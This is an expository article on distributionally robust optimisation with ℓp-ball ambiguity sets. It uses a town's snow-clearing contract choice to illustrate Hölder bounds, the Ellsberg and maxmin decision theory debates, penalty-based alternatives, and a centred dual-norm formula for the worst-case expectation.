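# Distributionally robust optimisation with ℓp balls around a nominal distribution

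## The decision problem, the nominal distribution and the norms

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing between options when the decision-maker has probabilities for the possible outcomes but does not fully trust them. The usual approach ranks options by their expected loss under a single probability distribution. A distributionally robust decision-maker considers a set of distributions, finds each option's highest expected loss across the set, and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. In the version with ℓp balls, the set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of a best guess, measured by an ℓp norm (a standard measure of the size of a vector).

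### A choice between three contracts

Suppose a town has to arrange its snow clearing before winter starts. Its planners distinguish four kinds of winter and have a best guess at the probability of each. They can rely on the town's own crew and pay overtime when needed (option A), sign a fixed-price contract (option B), or pay a contractor a retainer with surcharges in bad winters (option C). The table gives each option's cost above the regular budget, in units of €100,000.

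| | Mild | Ordinary | Hard | Severe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| A: own crew | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.4 |
| B: fixed price | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: retainer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each kind of winter is a *scenario*, and the cost of an option in a scenario is its *loss*. An option's losses form a vector z, so A has z = (0, 2, 4, 10). The best-guess probabilities form the *nominal distribution*, ŵ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An option's *expected loss* under a probability vector w is the sum of its losses weighted by their probabilities, w·z = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. For A under ŵ, that is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.4.

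On these numbers A has the lowest expected loss, but only 0.1 below C's. If the probability of a severe winter is δ higher than the planners thought, and that of a mild one δ lower, A's expected loss rises by 10δ and C's by only 3δ. C is therefore better than A once δ exceeds 0.1/7, or about 1.4 percentage points. At δ = 0.1 the distribution is w = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and the expected losses are 3.4 for A, 3 for B and 2.8 for C.

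### Where the nominal distribution comes from

Whether the planners could be wrong by ten points depends on how they arrived at ŵ. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the usual sources of a nominal distribution as prior beliefs, expert opinion, the errors of predictions made from historical data, and mixtures of these.

If the town has records of twenty winters, of which eight were mild, six ordinary, four hard and two severe, the observed frequencies are exactly ŵ. Had one of the mild winters been severe, the frequencies would have been (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15), and A would have lost to C by 2.9 to 2.65. Twenty winters give little information about rare events. If the true probability of a severe winter were 0.2, and winters were independent, a record of twenty would still contain two or fewer severe ones about 21% of the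 time. Using these frequencies also assumes that the coming winter will resemble the recorded ones, which a changing climate gives some reason to doubt.

A fitted model makes better use of limited data because it uses ordinary winters to estimate the probability of severe ones, but it requires an assumption about the form of the distribution. If snowfall does not follow a normal curve in the severe tail, a normal fit can give the wrong probability there, and more data from ordinary winters will not reveal the mistake. An expert's prior requires neither much data nor an assumed form, but the expert may never have seen a severe winter, may round 0.14 to 0.1, and may disagree with an equally qualified colleague.

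Errors in ŵ cause a further difficulty even when they are as likely to go one way as the other. The decision-maker picks the option with the lowest estimated loss, and an option is more likely to come out lowest if its loss has been underestimated. On average, then, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that several research communities found this effect separately and named it the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimization bias or overfitting. In the snow example, A is the main concern, because underestimating the probability of severe winters lowers A's estimated loss more than three times as much as C's and leaves B's unchanged.

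### Between stochastic programming and robust optimisation

Let P be the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker is prepared to consider. This is the *ambiguity set*. The *worst-case expectation* of an option is its largest expected loss over all w in P, and the decision problem is to make that number small:

minimise over options x: the maximum over w in P of w·z(x),

where z(x) is the loss vector of option x. It is a *min-max problem* with two layers. The inner one fixes an option and searches for the distribution that hurts it most, a search that Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. The outer one compares options by the result. (Economists know the same rule, stated for utilities, as maxmin expected utility.) The worst distribution can differ from one option to the next, so the method does not amount to swapping ŵ for a gloomier guess.

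How much this changes the decision depends on the size of P. The snow example shows the range:

| Ambiguity set | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ŵ alone | 2.4 | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| ŵ and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 3.4 | 3 | 2.8 | C |
| Every distribution on the four scenarios | 10 | 3 | 5 | B |

When P contains only ŵ, this is a *stochastic programming* problem, which takes the distribution as known and minimises the expected loss. Beale and Dantzig introduced stochastic programming independently in 1955. When P contains every distribution on the scenarios, the worst one puts all its probability on the scenario with the largest loss, so the expected loss equals that largest loss. This is a *robust optimisation* problem, which uses only the list of possible outcomes and goes back to Soyster in 1973. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally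 Robust Optimization* (2025) states both limits for finitely many scenarios.

Stochastic programming relies on ŵ, which may be wrong. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities, so the town would buy the fixed-price contract even if a severe winter had a probability of one in a million. Shida and Ito (2025) make the same contrast for control engineering in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, where a controller built for the worst value of every disturbance can be excessively expensive to run. With a moderate ambiguity set, the probabilities still affect the decision, but they need not be exact.

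The distributionally robust problem is also a robust optimisation problem in another sense. Rahimian and Mehrotra point out that with finitely many scenarios the probability vector can be treated as the uncertain parameter, so the decision-maker guards against the worst w in P just as a robust optimiser guards against the worst outcome in a list. The inner search is simple because w·z is linear in w. A worst-case w can always be found at the edge of P, and adding mixtures of distributions already in P never makes the worst case worse. In the middle row of the table, the town could add every mixture of the two distributions and get the same answers.

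In a 1958 study that most surveys treat as the origin of the field, Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and took the worst case over all distributions with that mean and variance. Such early ambiguity sets were not centred on a best guess. Because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, these sets always include some that ample data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues describe how this led researchers in the 2010s to sets that contain all distributions near a reference distribution, typically the observed frequencies. The decision-maker can tune the size of such a set, and at size zero it contains only the reference distribution.

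### Distance between two distributions

To say what "near" means, look at the vector of changes v = w − ŵ. For w = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) it is (−0.1, 0, 0, 0.1). A norm turns this vector into a single number, and three norms are in common use:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖v‖1 = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|, here 0.2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖v‖2 = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), here about 0.141.
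- The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, here 0.1.

All three norms belong to one family. For finite p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is ‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p). As p grows, the norm depends more on the largest entry in absolute value, and at p = ∞ it depends on that entry alone. For a fixed v, the norm never increases with p, as the values 0.2, 0.141 and 0.1 illustrate.

The *ℓp ball* of *radius* ε around ŵ is the set of all probability vectors w with ‖w − ŵ‖p ≤ ε. Rahimian and Mehrotra interpret the radius as a measure of the decision-maker's belief in the nominal distribution, with a smaller ε for a firmer belief. The ℓ∞ ball limits each probability separately, so that ŵᵢ − ε ≤ wᵢ ≤ ŵᵢ + ε. With ε = 0.1 the town allows a mild winter any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and a severe one any probability from 0 to 0.2. The ℓ1 ball limits the total change across all scenarios,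 so a larger change in one leaves less for the others. Statisticians more often use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Nielsen and Sun (2017) note in *Clustering in Hilbert simplex geometry* that the ℓ1 distance is exactly twice the total variation distance.

For sequences of decisions with uncertain transition probabilities, *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) describes the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls as the two most common models of uncertainty. The ℓ1 ball came first in this literature and remains the most used, according to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024).

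Within each of these balls, only the probabilities vary, while the scenarios and their losses stay fixed. If the planners forgot to list a winter with an ice storm that brings down the power lines, no choice of radius will add it to the scenarios.

### The dual exponent and Hölder's inequality

The decision-maker limits the distance between w and ŵ but cares about the expected loss, which differs between the two distributions by v·z. Hölder's inequality connects the distance to this difference. For each p there is a *dual exponent* q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1 with 1/∞ counted as zero. The exponent 2 is its own dual, 1 and ∞ are dual to each other, and p = 3 goes with q = 1.5. The inequality, in the form that *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives for vectors, is

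v·z ≤ ‖v‖p ‖z‖q.

With p = q = 2 it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

When p = 1, replacing every |zᵢ| by the largest of them can only increase the sum of the |vᵢ||zᵢ|, and the new sum is ‖v‖1 ‖z‖∞. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof uses Young's inequality, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q for all non-negative a and b. If v and z are scaled so that ‖v‖p = 1 and ‖z‖q = 1, applying Young's inequality to each product |vᵢ||zᵢ| and adding up over the scenarios bounds the sum by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Undoing the scaling gives the result.

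As a numerical check for option A, with v = (−0.1, 0, 0, 0.1) and z = (0, 2, 4, 10), the true expected loss rises by v·z = 1.0, from 2.4 to 3.4.

| p | q | ‖v‖p | ‖z‖q | Upper bound on v·z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.141 | 10.95 | 1.55 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 16 | 1.6 |

All three bounds hold, but none is tight. For p between 1 and ∞, equality requires that each vᵢ have the same sign as zᵢ and that |vᵢ|^p be proportional to |zᵢ|^q. For p = 2, this makes v a positive multiple of z, so the most damaging change would add probability to every scenario in proportion to its loss. No change between two probability distributions can do that, because any probability added to one scenario must be taken from others. Still, the inequality converts a limit ε on the distance into a limit ε‖z‖q on the extra expected loss, and this is the starting point for the dual-norm formula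 for the worst case.

### The balls inside the triangle

With three outcomes, each distribution can be drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle, where each corner gives one outcome probability 1. If we merge the hard and severe winters into one outcome, the nominal distribution becomes ŵ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a point near the middle, and we can draw the three balls of radius 0.1 around it.

| Ball | Shape in the triangle | Most probability that can pass from one outcome to another, the third unchanged | Distance from centre to boundary |
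|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | regular hexagon | 0.05 | 0.061 to 0.071 |
| ℓ2 | disc | 0.071 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | regular hexagon | 0.1 | 0.122 to 0.141 |

In three-dimensional space the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron, and the plane of vectors whose entries sum to one cuts it in a hexagon, as Nielsen and Sun explain. The same plane cuts the ℓ2 ball, a sphere, in a disc and the ℓ∞ ball, a cube, in another hexagon. The ℓ1 hexagon lies inside the disc, and the disc lies inside the ℓ∞ hexagon.

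The two hexagons have the same shape and orientation. When three changes add up to zero, the size of the largest equals the combined size of the other two, so ‖v‖1 = 2‖v‖∞. On three outcomes, an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2 is therefore the same set as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. With four or more outcomes, the balls differ by more than scale, so a picture of the triangle can be misleading. The changes (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0, 0, 0.1) both have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, but their ℓ1 norms are 0.4 and 0.2. In the snow example, the first raises A's expected loss to 3.6 and the second raises it to 3.4.

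The plane and the edges of the triangle represent two constraints that Hölder's inequality does not include. The plane represents the constraint that the entries of v sum to zero, which holds because probabilities sum to one. Option B, for example, has a loss of 3 in every scenario, so its expected loss is 3 under every distribution, but the inequality with p = 1 and a radius of 0.2 gives an upper bound of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on the increase.

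The triangle has edges because no probability can fall below zero. If ŵ is close to an edge, or the radius is large, part of the ball lies outside the triangle, and the ambiguity set is only the part inside. Whether removing the outside part changes the worst case depends on the losses. A's worst case under the ℓ1 norm moves probability from mild winters to severe ones. Mild winters have probability 0.4, so the edge has no effect up to a radius of 0.8. For a ski resort with the reverse losses, (10, 4, 2, 0), the worst case moves probability from severe winters to mild ones. Severe winters have probability only 0.1, so beyond a radius of 0.2 any further probability has to come from hard winters, which raises the resort's expected loss by less per point moved.

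## Deciding whether to plan for the worst distribution

A decision-maker who replaces a single distribution with an ambiguity set still needs a rule for ranking options. One rule is to rank them by their worst expected loss over the set. Decision theorists have argued about this rule for over sixty years, and much of the argument concerns a simple bet.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor draws one ball and wins $100 if its colour matches the bet.

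| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II: black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People typically prefer I to II and IV to III. No single distribution fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black, but preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and so that black is more probable than red.

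The two choices also violate the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage, which holds that outcomes on which two options agree should not affect the choice between them. I and II agree on yellow, as do III and IV, and without the yellow column the pairs are identical. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms in such cases nor wish to, even after reflection. His evidence was informal, and he wrote that he had collected people's answers to a similar puzzle with two urns "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, later looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the known and the unknown colours, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. The urn example is therefore better evidence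 that such choices can be defended than that most people make them.

An ℓp ball around the nominal distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does not produce the pattern. Swapping red and black leaves the ball unchanged, so bets I and II have the same worst-case (lowest) expected winnings, and so do III and IV. In an ℓ1 ball of radius ε, for example, at most ε/2 of probability can move from one colour to another, so the lowest probability of red is 1/3 − ε/2, and the lowest probability of black is the same.

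The bettor knows for certain only that red has probability 1/3, but the ball includes distributions that give red other probabilities. Adding this fact as a constraint breaks both ties. The table shows the lowest expected winnings at ε = 0.2.

| Bet | Ball alone | Ball with red fixed at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | $23.33 | $33.33 |
| II: black | $23.33 | $23.33 |
| III: red or yellow | $56.67 | $56.67 |
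| IV: black or yellow | $56.67 | $66.67 |

Any radius above zero now gives the usual choices. At ε = 2/3 the set contains every distribution that fits the description of the urn, with the probability of black anywhere between 0 and 2/3.

In applied problems, too, firm knowledge about the distribution should be added as extra constraints on the ball. Suppose the snow-clearing town uses a century of temperature records to estimate the probability of a mild winter at 0.4. With an ℓ1 radius of 0.2, fixing that probability lowers option A's worst-case expected loss from 3.4 to 3.2, because any extra probability of a severe winter must then come from ordinary winters, which already incur a loss. A smaller radius would also lower A's worst case, but it would exclude errors in the probability of a severe winter that are consistent with the records.

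### The maxmin theorem

Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under one distribution. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proved a counterpart for sets of distributions. In their setting, an option gives a lottery with known odds for each state of the world. A mixture of two options uses a device with known odds, such as a coin, to decide which of the two applies.

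| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The decision-maker can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive. |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two options in the same proportion with the same constant option does not change their order. |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse. |
| Monotonicity | An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
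| Uncertainty aversion | If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | The decision-maker is not indifferent between all options. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of distributions such that the decision-maker prefers the option whose minimum expected utility over the distributions in C is higher. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point, and C is unique if the sixth axiom also holds.

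Two of these axioms matter most, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence, and the urn illustrates both. With red fixed and ε = 0.2, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth $23.33 in the worst case. If a fair coin decides between them, each bet hedges the other, and the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, which is worth $33.33. Uncertainty aversion allows the mixture to be better. The ordinary independence axiom would rule this out. It applies to mixtures with any third option, so if black and yellow are equally good, mixing each with yellow should leave them equally good, and the coin toss would be worth no more than yellow alone. Certainty-independence covers only mixtures with constant options, which cannot serve as a hedge.

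An ℓp ball, cut off at the edges of the probability triangle and with any linear constraints added, is closed and convex, so a planner who plans for the worst distribution in it satisfies the first five axioms. The axioms imply only that C is closed and convex, so C need not be a ball or reflect any evidence. Nehring (2016) makes the general point that a representation theorem describes a class of behaviour compactly without explaining it. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, note that robust optimisers often build the set from data, as a confidence region for the true distribution. In that case the axioms support the worst-case rule, but the choice of set has to be justified by the data.

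One can also accept a set of distributions without ranking options by their minimum expected utility. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, an option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively better if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. The objective ranking leaves many pairs unranked. If the town's set contains only ŵ and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), option C is objectively better than B because it is better under both distributions, but A and C are unranked because A is better under the first and worse under the second. C ranks highest subjectively.

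### Other ways of describing the set

The worst-case rule is older than its axioms. Scarf's newsvendor of 1958 orders Q papers at a cost c each, sells them at a price s, and knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand D. Expected profit is sμ − cQ − s·E[(D − Q)⁺], where (D − Q)⁺ is the unmet demand. Unmet demand equals half of |D − Q| + D − Q, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expectation of |D − Q| is at most √(σ² + (Q − μ)²). Substituting this bound and choosing the best Q gives

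Q = μ + (σ/2)·(√((s − c)/c) − √(c/(s − c))),

provided the margin is wide enough to make ordering worthwhile at all. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) contains a compact proof that this rule is optimal.

With c = €1, s = €4, μ = 100 and σ = 30, the robust order is 117 papers. If demand were known to be normal, the best order would be 120, and ordering 117 instead would cost the vendor less than €0.25 of the maximum expected profit of about €262. But the worst distribution has demand of 83 with probability 3/4 and 152 with probability 1/4, which a vendor with a year of sales records could easily rule out.

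In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed the *contamination set*, which contains every mixture (1 − ε)ŵ + εr of the nominal distribution ŵ and any distribution r. The worst-case expected loss over this set is (1 − ε) times the nominal expected loss plus ε times the largest loss. At ε = 0.1 this is 3.16 for option A. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2 contains the whole set but gives 3.4, because the ball allows all the extra probability of a severe winter to come from mild ones, whereas contamination lowers every probability by at most a tenth of its value. Contamination suits a planner who thinks the model is right nine times out of ten and doesn't know what distribution applies the rest of the time.

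Philosophers use Isaac Levi's term *credal set* for a convex set of distributions that represents a person's beliefs. All the sets above can be read as credal sets. Instead of the worst-case rule, Levi recommended a rule that first discards options that are not best under any distribution in the set. In the town example, if the set contains all mixtures of the two distributions, this step removes B and keeps A and C.

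### A penalty instead of a boundary

A ball treats every distribution inside it as a full candidate and ignores every distribution outside. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer rule in 2001, under the name *multiplier preferences*. All distributions are candidates, but those far from ŵ carry a penalty. In terms of losses, an option's value is

the maximum over all w of w·z − θ·Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/ŵᵢ).

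The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far w is from ŵ, and a larger θ means more trust in ŵ. The maximum has a closed form, θ·log Σ ŵᵢ exp(zᵢ/θ), and the distribution that attains it multiplies each nominal probability by exp(zᵢ/θ) and rescales. With θ = 10, the maximum is 2.90 for option A, 3 for B and 2.55 for C. A's worst distribution is about (0.30, 0.27, 0.22, 0.20), which doubles the probability of a severe winter. C loses less in a severe winter, so its worst distribution raises that probability only to 0.13.

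The *variational preferences* that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006 allow any suitable convex penalty. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe this generalisation as a relaxation of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. It weakens certainty-independence, so rescaling the losses can change the ranking of the options. If every loss in the snow example is multiplied by ten and θ stays at 10, the values become 77.0 for A, 30 for B and 31.8 for C, so the town should now buy the fixed-price contract. Under a ball of fixed radius, multiplying all losses by ten never changes the ranking. A planner who thinks that caution should grow with the stakes has a reason to prefer the penalty.

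The difference is smaller for a single problem. Jin and colleagues show that, for sets defined by divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, minimising over a ball is equivalent to minimising with a penalty at one particular value of θ. But that value depends on the losses, so it does not carry over to the next problem.

Hansen and Sargent also distinguish doubt about how much weight each of several models deserves from doubt about whether any of them is correct, which a single set can conflate. A ball around the weights addresses only the first. If every model gives a severe winter a probability below 0.12, reweighting the models cannot raise it above 0.12.

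### Objections and replies

The recommendation can depend heavily on the set of distributions considered. With an ℓ1 ball of radius ε ≤ 0.8, the worst-case expected loss is 2.4 + 5ε for A, 2.5 + 1.5ε for C and 3 for B. A is therefore best up to a radius of about 0.03, C from there to 0.33, and B beyond that. Choosing a radius is partly arbitrary, as choosing a probability is, but here it requires a much less precise judgement. C is best over a tenfold range of radii, whereas under a single distribution a shift of 1.4 percentage points in probability can reverse the choice between A and C.

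The rule also leads people to refuse favourable bets. Suppose an event has a nominal probability of 0.5, and an ℓ1 radius of 0.2 lets it range from 0.4 to 0.6. One bet wins €110 if the event happens and loses €100 if it does not. Its expected value is €5 at the nominal distribution but −€16 in the worst case. The opposite bet, on the event not happening, has the same values, so the decision-maker refuses both, even though together they pay €10 for certain. Someone who assigned the event any single probability and cared only about expected money would take at least one of them. The refusals happen because the decision-maker assesses each bet against its own worst distribution, although the event can have only one probability. Assessed together, the bets have a worst case of +€10 and the decision-maker accepts them. Decision-makers should therefore combine related decisions before applying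 the rule, which is difficult when the bets arrive years apart or go to different departments.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, attack the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Their main argument concerns how a bettor responds to new information. Suppose a bettor uses the widest urn set, in which black has any probability from 0 to 2/3, and holds "black or yellow", which guarantees $66.67. Before the payout, someone offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, to let the bettor switch from black to red. If the ball is not yellow, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so the worst-case rule favours switching. But planning to switch amounts to holding "red or yellow", which guarantees only $33.33. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to $33.33 not to be told. In similar examples in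 Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of the article, a bettor chooses an option that is worse in every state, or lets money already spent affect a later choice.

They also offer a different explanation of the urn choices. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet often knows more than the person who accepts it, or can influence the odds, so caution is sensible. On their account, people carry this habit over to an urn that nobody can manipulate. Where there is a real opponent, they would rather model that opponent with game theory than treat caution as a matter of taste.

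In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the critics' examples but disputes that the behaviour in them is embarrassing. A theory can combine any two of three things, but not all three: complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people later carry out. On this reading, an ambiguity-averse person still values information, and refuses it only when there is no other way to commit to a plan. If the bettor could sign a contract to stay with black, they would have no reason to avoid the news. Siniscalchi says that calling such behaviour embarrassing expresses the critics' own preferences.

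Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question whether a rational person must always follow those axioms. They consider a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could pick numbers that satisfy the axioms, but could not justify them to a bereaved parent. They conclude that rationality requires both coherence and justification, that the two can conflict, and that in some cases no choice is perfectly rational. As alternatives, they suggest a worst-case analysis or a default, such as leaving the package as it is unless there is good reason to change it. In a closing reply, *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs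 reasonable.

*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of the objections do not apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that urn examples do not explain well why sensible people behave cautiously.

The dynamic objections are weak for a problem like the town's, where the planners sign one contract and learn nothing useful before winter. They are much stronger when data arrive between decisions, because the planner may later abandon a worst-case plan.

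### Just outside the set

Planners who cannot state an exact distribution probably cannot state an exact set of distributions either. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) examine what happens to a worst-case guarantee at distributions slightly outside the set. For example, a seller may know only that the median buyer values a product at €100. A price of €100 guarantees an expected revenue of at least €50 per buyer, because at least half of the buyers will buy, and no other price guarantees as much. But if the median is €99.99, every buyer may value the product at €99.99, in which case the seller earns nothing.

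Ball and Kattwinkel find the same fragility in published solutions for pricing, persuasion, delegation and incentive contracts. It often arises because the worst distribution is concentrated on a few points and the optimal policy is fitted exactly to it. They recommend enlarging the set to include all distributions within a small distance of those already in it, using a distance under which moving a valuation from €100 to €99.99 is a small change, and then solving the problem again.

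This problem does not arise with a fixed list of scenarios. By Hölder's inequality, a distribution at an ℓ1 distance of 0.01 from the edge of the ball can raise option A's expected loss by at most 0.1 above the worst case. But each scenario has a fixed loss, which can be wrong if the actual loss jumps at a threshold. Suppose the contractor's surcharge starts at 50 cm of snow and the planners represent a hard winter by 49 cm. Option C then costs more in a hard winter with 51 cm than its entry in the table. If a loss jumps at a threshold, planners should put scenarios on both sides of it.

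### A test for using the criterion

The following checks, taken in order, show whether a problem calls for the worst case.

1. Find out whether the doubt matters. If one option has the lowest expected loss under every distribution in the set, choose it. No rule for ambiguity is needed.
2. Separate unknown probabilities from unpleasant outcomes. For dice, or for an insurer with millions of similar policies, use a single distribution. If large losses are especially harmful, increase them in the loss vector. Widening the set to express a dislike of large losses misstates what is known about the probabilities.
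3. Look for defensible weights on the candidate distributions, for instance from forecasters with track records. A distribution over distributions then uses more of the evidence than a worst case does. For one decision judged by expected loss, it reduces to its average. Equal weights on the town's two distributions give (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15), under which C is better than A. Keep the full second-order distribution if data will arrive before a later decision, because the weights will change. It is also useful for a planner who dislikes disagreement among the candidates. The *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji gives extra weight to the distributions with bad expected losses without relying on the worst one alone.
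4. If no weights are defensible, consider the stakes and who controls the odds. The worst case suits decisions that are hard to reverse, and those where an opponent can influence the probabilities. If an acceptable status quo exists and waiting is cheap, keeping it may be easier to justify.
5. Look at the worst distribution itself, and at what the robust option costs if ŵ is right. If the evidence already excludes that distribution, add the missing constraint and solve again.

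The town has little evidence on severe winters, no basis for weighting one distribution against another, and a contract that it cannot change in January. With an ℓ1 radius of 0.2, the probability of a severe winter under A's worst distribution is 0.2, twice the best guess, and twenty years of records are too few to rule that out. C's expected cost is €10,000 higher than A's if the best guess is right, and €60,000 lower if A's worst distribution is right.

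## Bounding the worst-case expectation with the dual norm

Under an ℓ1 ball, the planners can find the worst distribution by inspection, because it moves probability from the cheapest winter to the dearest. Other norms need a general method. As long as the radius is small enough that no probability turns negative, the worst-case expectation over an ℓp ball is

ŵ·z + ε × (the minimum over constants c of ‖z − c‖q),

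where q is the dual exponent and z − c is the loss vector with the same number c subtracted from every entry. The minimum is the *centred dual norm* of the losses, and it measures how far they spread around a single central value. A planner can therefore compute the ordinary expected loss and add a penalty, the radius times the spread, without searching over distributions at all.

### From Hölder's inequality to the centred bound

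With v = w − ŵ, the expected loss under w is ŵ·z + v·z. The worst case is thus ŵ·z plus the largest value of v·z over the shifts v that meet three conditions:

- The norm ‖v‖p is at most ε.
- The entries of v sum to zero.
- No entry of ŵ + v is negative.

Hölder's inequality uses only the limit on the norm. It caps v·z at ε‖z‖q, and so

worst-case expectation ≤ ŵ·z + ε‖z‖q.

With ε = 0.1, this uncentred bound for option A is 3.4 for p = 1, 3.495 for p = 2 and 4.0 for p = ∞. The bound is valid but loose, because it adds a penalty even to the fixed-price option B.

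The sum-to-zero condition removes this slack. For any constant c, v·(z − c) = v·z − c(v₁ + … + vₙ) = v·z, because the entries of v sum to zero. Subtracting c from every loss therefore leaves the gain from the shift unchanged but can make the norm on the right-hand side much smaller. Applying Hölder's inequality to z − c gives v·z ≤ ε‖z − c‖q for every c, and the tightest bound comes from the c that minimises the norm.

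For option A with p = 2, subtracting c = 4 from each loss gives the centred losses (−4, −2, 0, 6). Their length is √56 ≈ 7.48, compared with √120 ≈ 10.95 for the original losses, so the bound falls from 3.495 to 3.148. Using c = 5 instead gives a slightly looser but still valid bound of 3.175.

A planner can check a computed worst case by hand, because every constant gives a valid upper bound and every permitted shift gives a lower bound. For instance, the shift (−0.07, 0, 0, 0.07) has length 0.099, so it lies inside the ball, and it raises A's expected loss by 0.7, to 3.1. The constant c = 5 gives an upper bound of 3.175, so the true worst case lies between 3.1 and 3.175.

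### The shift that attains the bound

To close the gap, we need a shift whose gain equals ε‖z − c‖q. Lagrange multipliers suggest its form. At the best shift for 1 < p < ∞, the marginal gain from moving a little more probability into scenario i must balance the marginal cost of using up the radius, which is proportional to |vᵢ|^(p−1). The marginal gain is zᵢ − c, where c is the multiplier on the sum-to-zero condition. Solving for vᵢ gives a shift proportional to |zᵢ − c|^(1/(p−1)), with the sign of zᵢ − c. Since 1/(p − 1) = q − 1, the candidate is

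vᵢ = ε · sign(zᵢ − c) · |zᵢ − c|^(q−1) / ‖z − c‖q^(q−1).

The shift moves probability from scenarios with losses below c to those with losses above c. If all the losses are equal, the denominator is zero, but no shift changes the expected loss, so the formula holds trivially.

Now let c be the constant that minimises ‖z − c‖q, and check the candidate.

1. *It sums to zero.* Minimising ‖z − c‖q is the same as minimising the sum of |zᵢ − c|^q. The derivative of that sum with respect to c is −q times the sum of sign(zᵢ − c)|zᵢ − c|^(q−1), which must be zero at the minimum. Up to scale, these terms are the entries of v.
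2. *It has norm ε.* Because p(q − 1) = q, raising the entries of v/ε to the power p in absolute value and adding them up gives the sum of |zᵢ − c|^q divided by ‖z − c‖q^q, which is 1.
3. *It gains the full amount.* Since v sums to zero, v·z = v·(z − c). Each product is ε|zᵢ − c|^q / ‖z − c‖q^(q−1), and these add up to ε‖z − c‖q.

The gain from this shift equals the upper bound, so the formula is exact whenever ŵ + v has no negative entry. Otherwise, it still gives an upper bound on the worst case, but that bound can be too large.

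The constant c that gives the tightest upper bound also separates the scenarios that gain probability from those that lose it. As the derivative in the first check shows, this choice of c makes the probability added equal to the probability removed.

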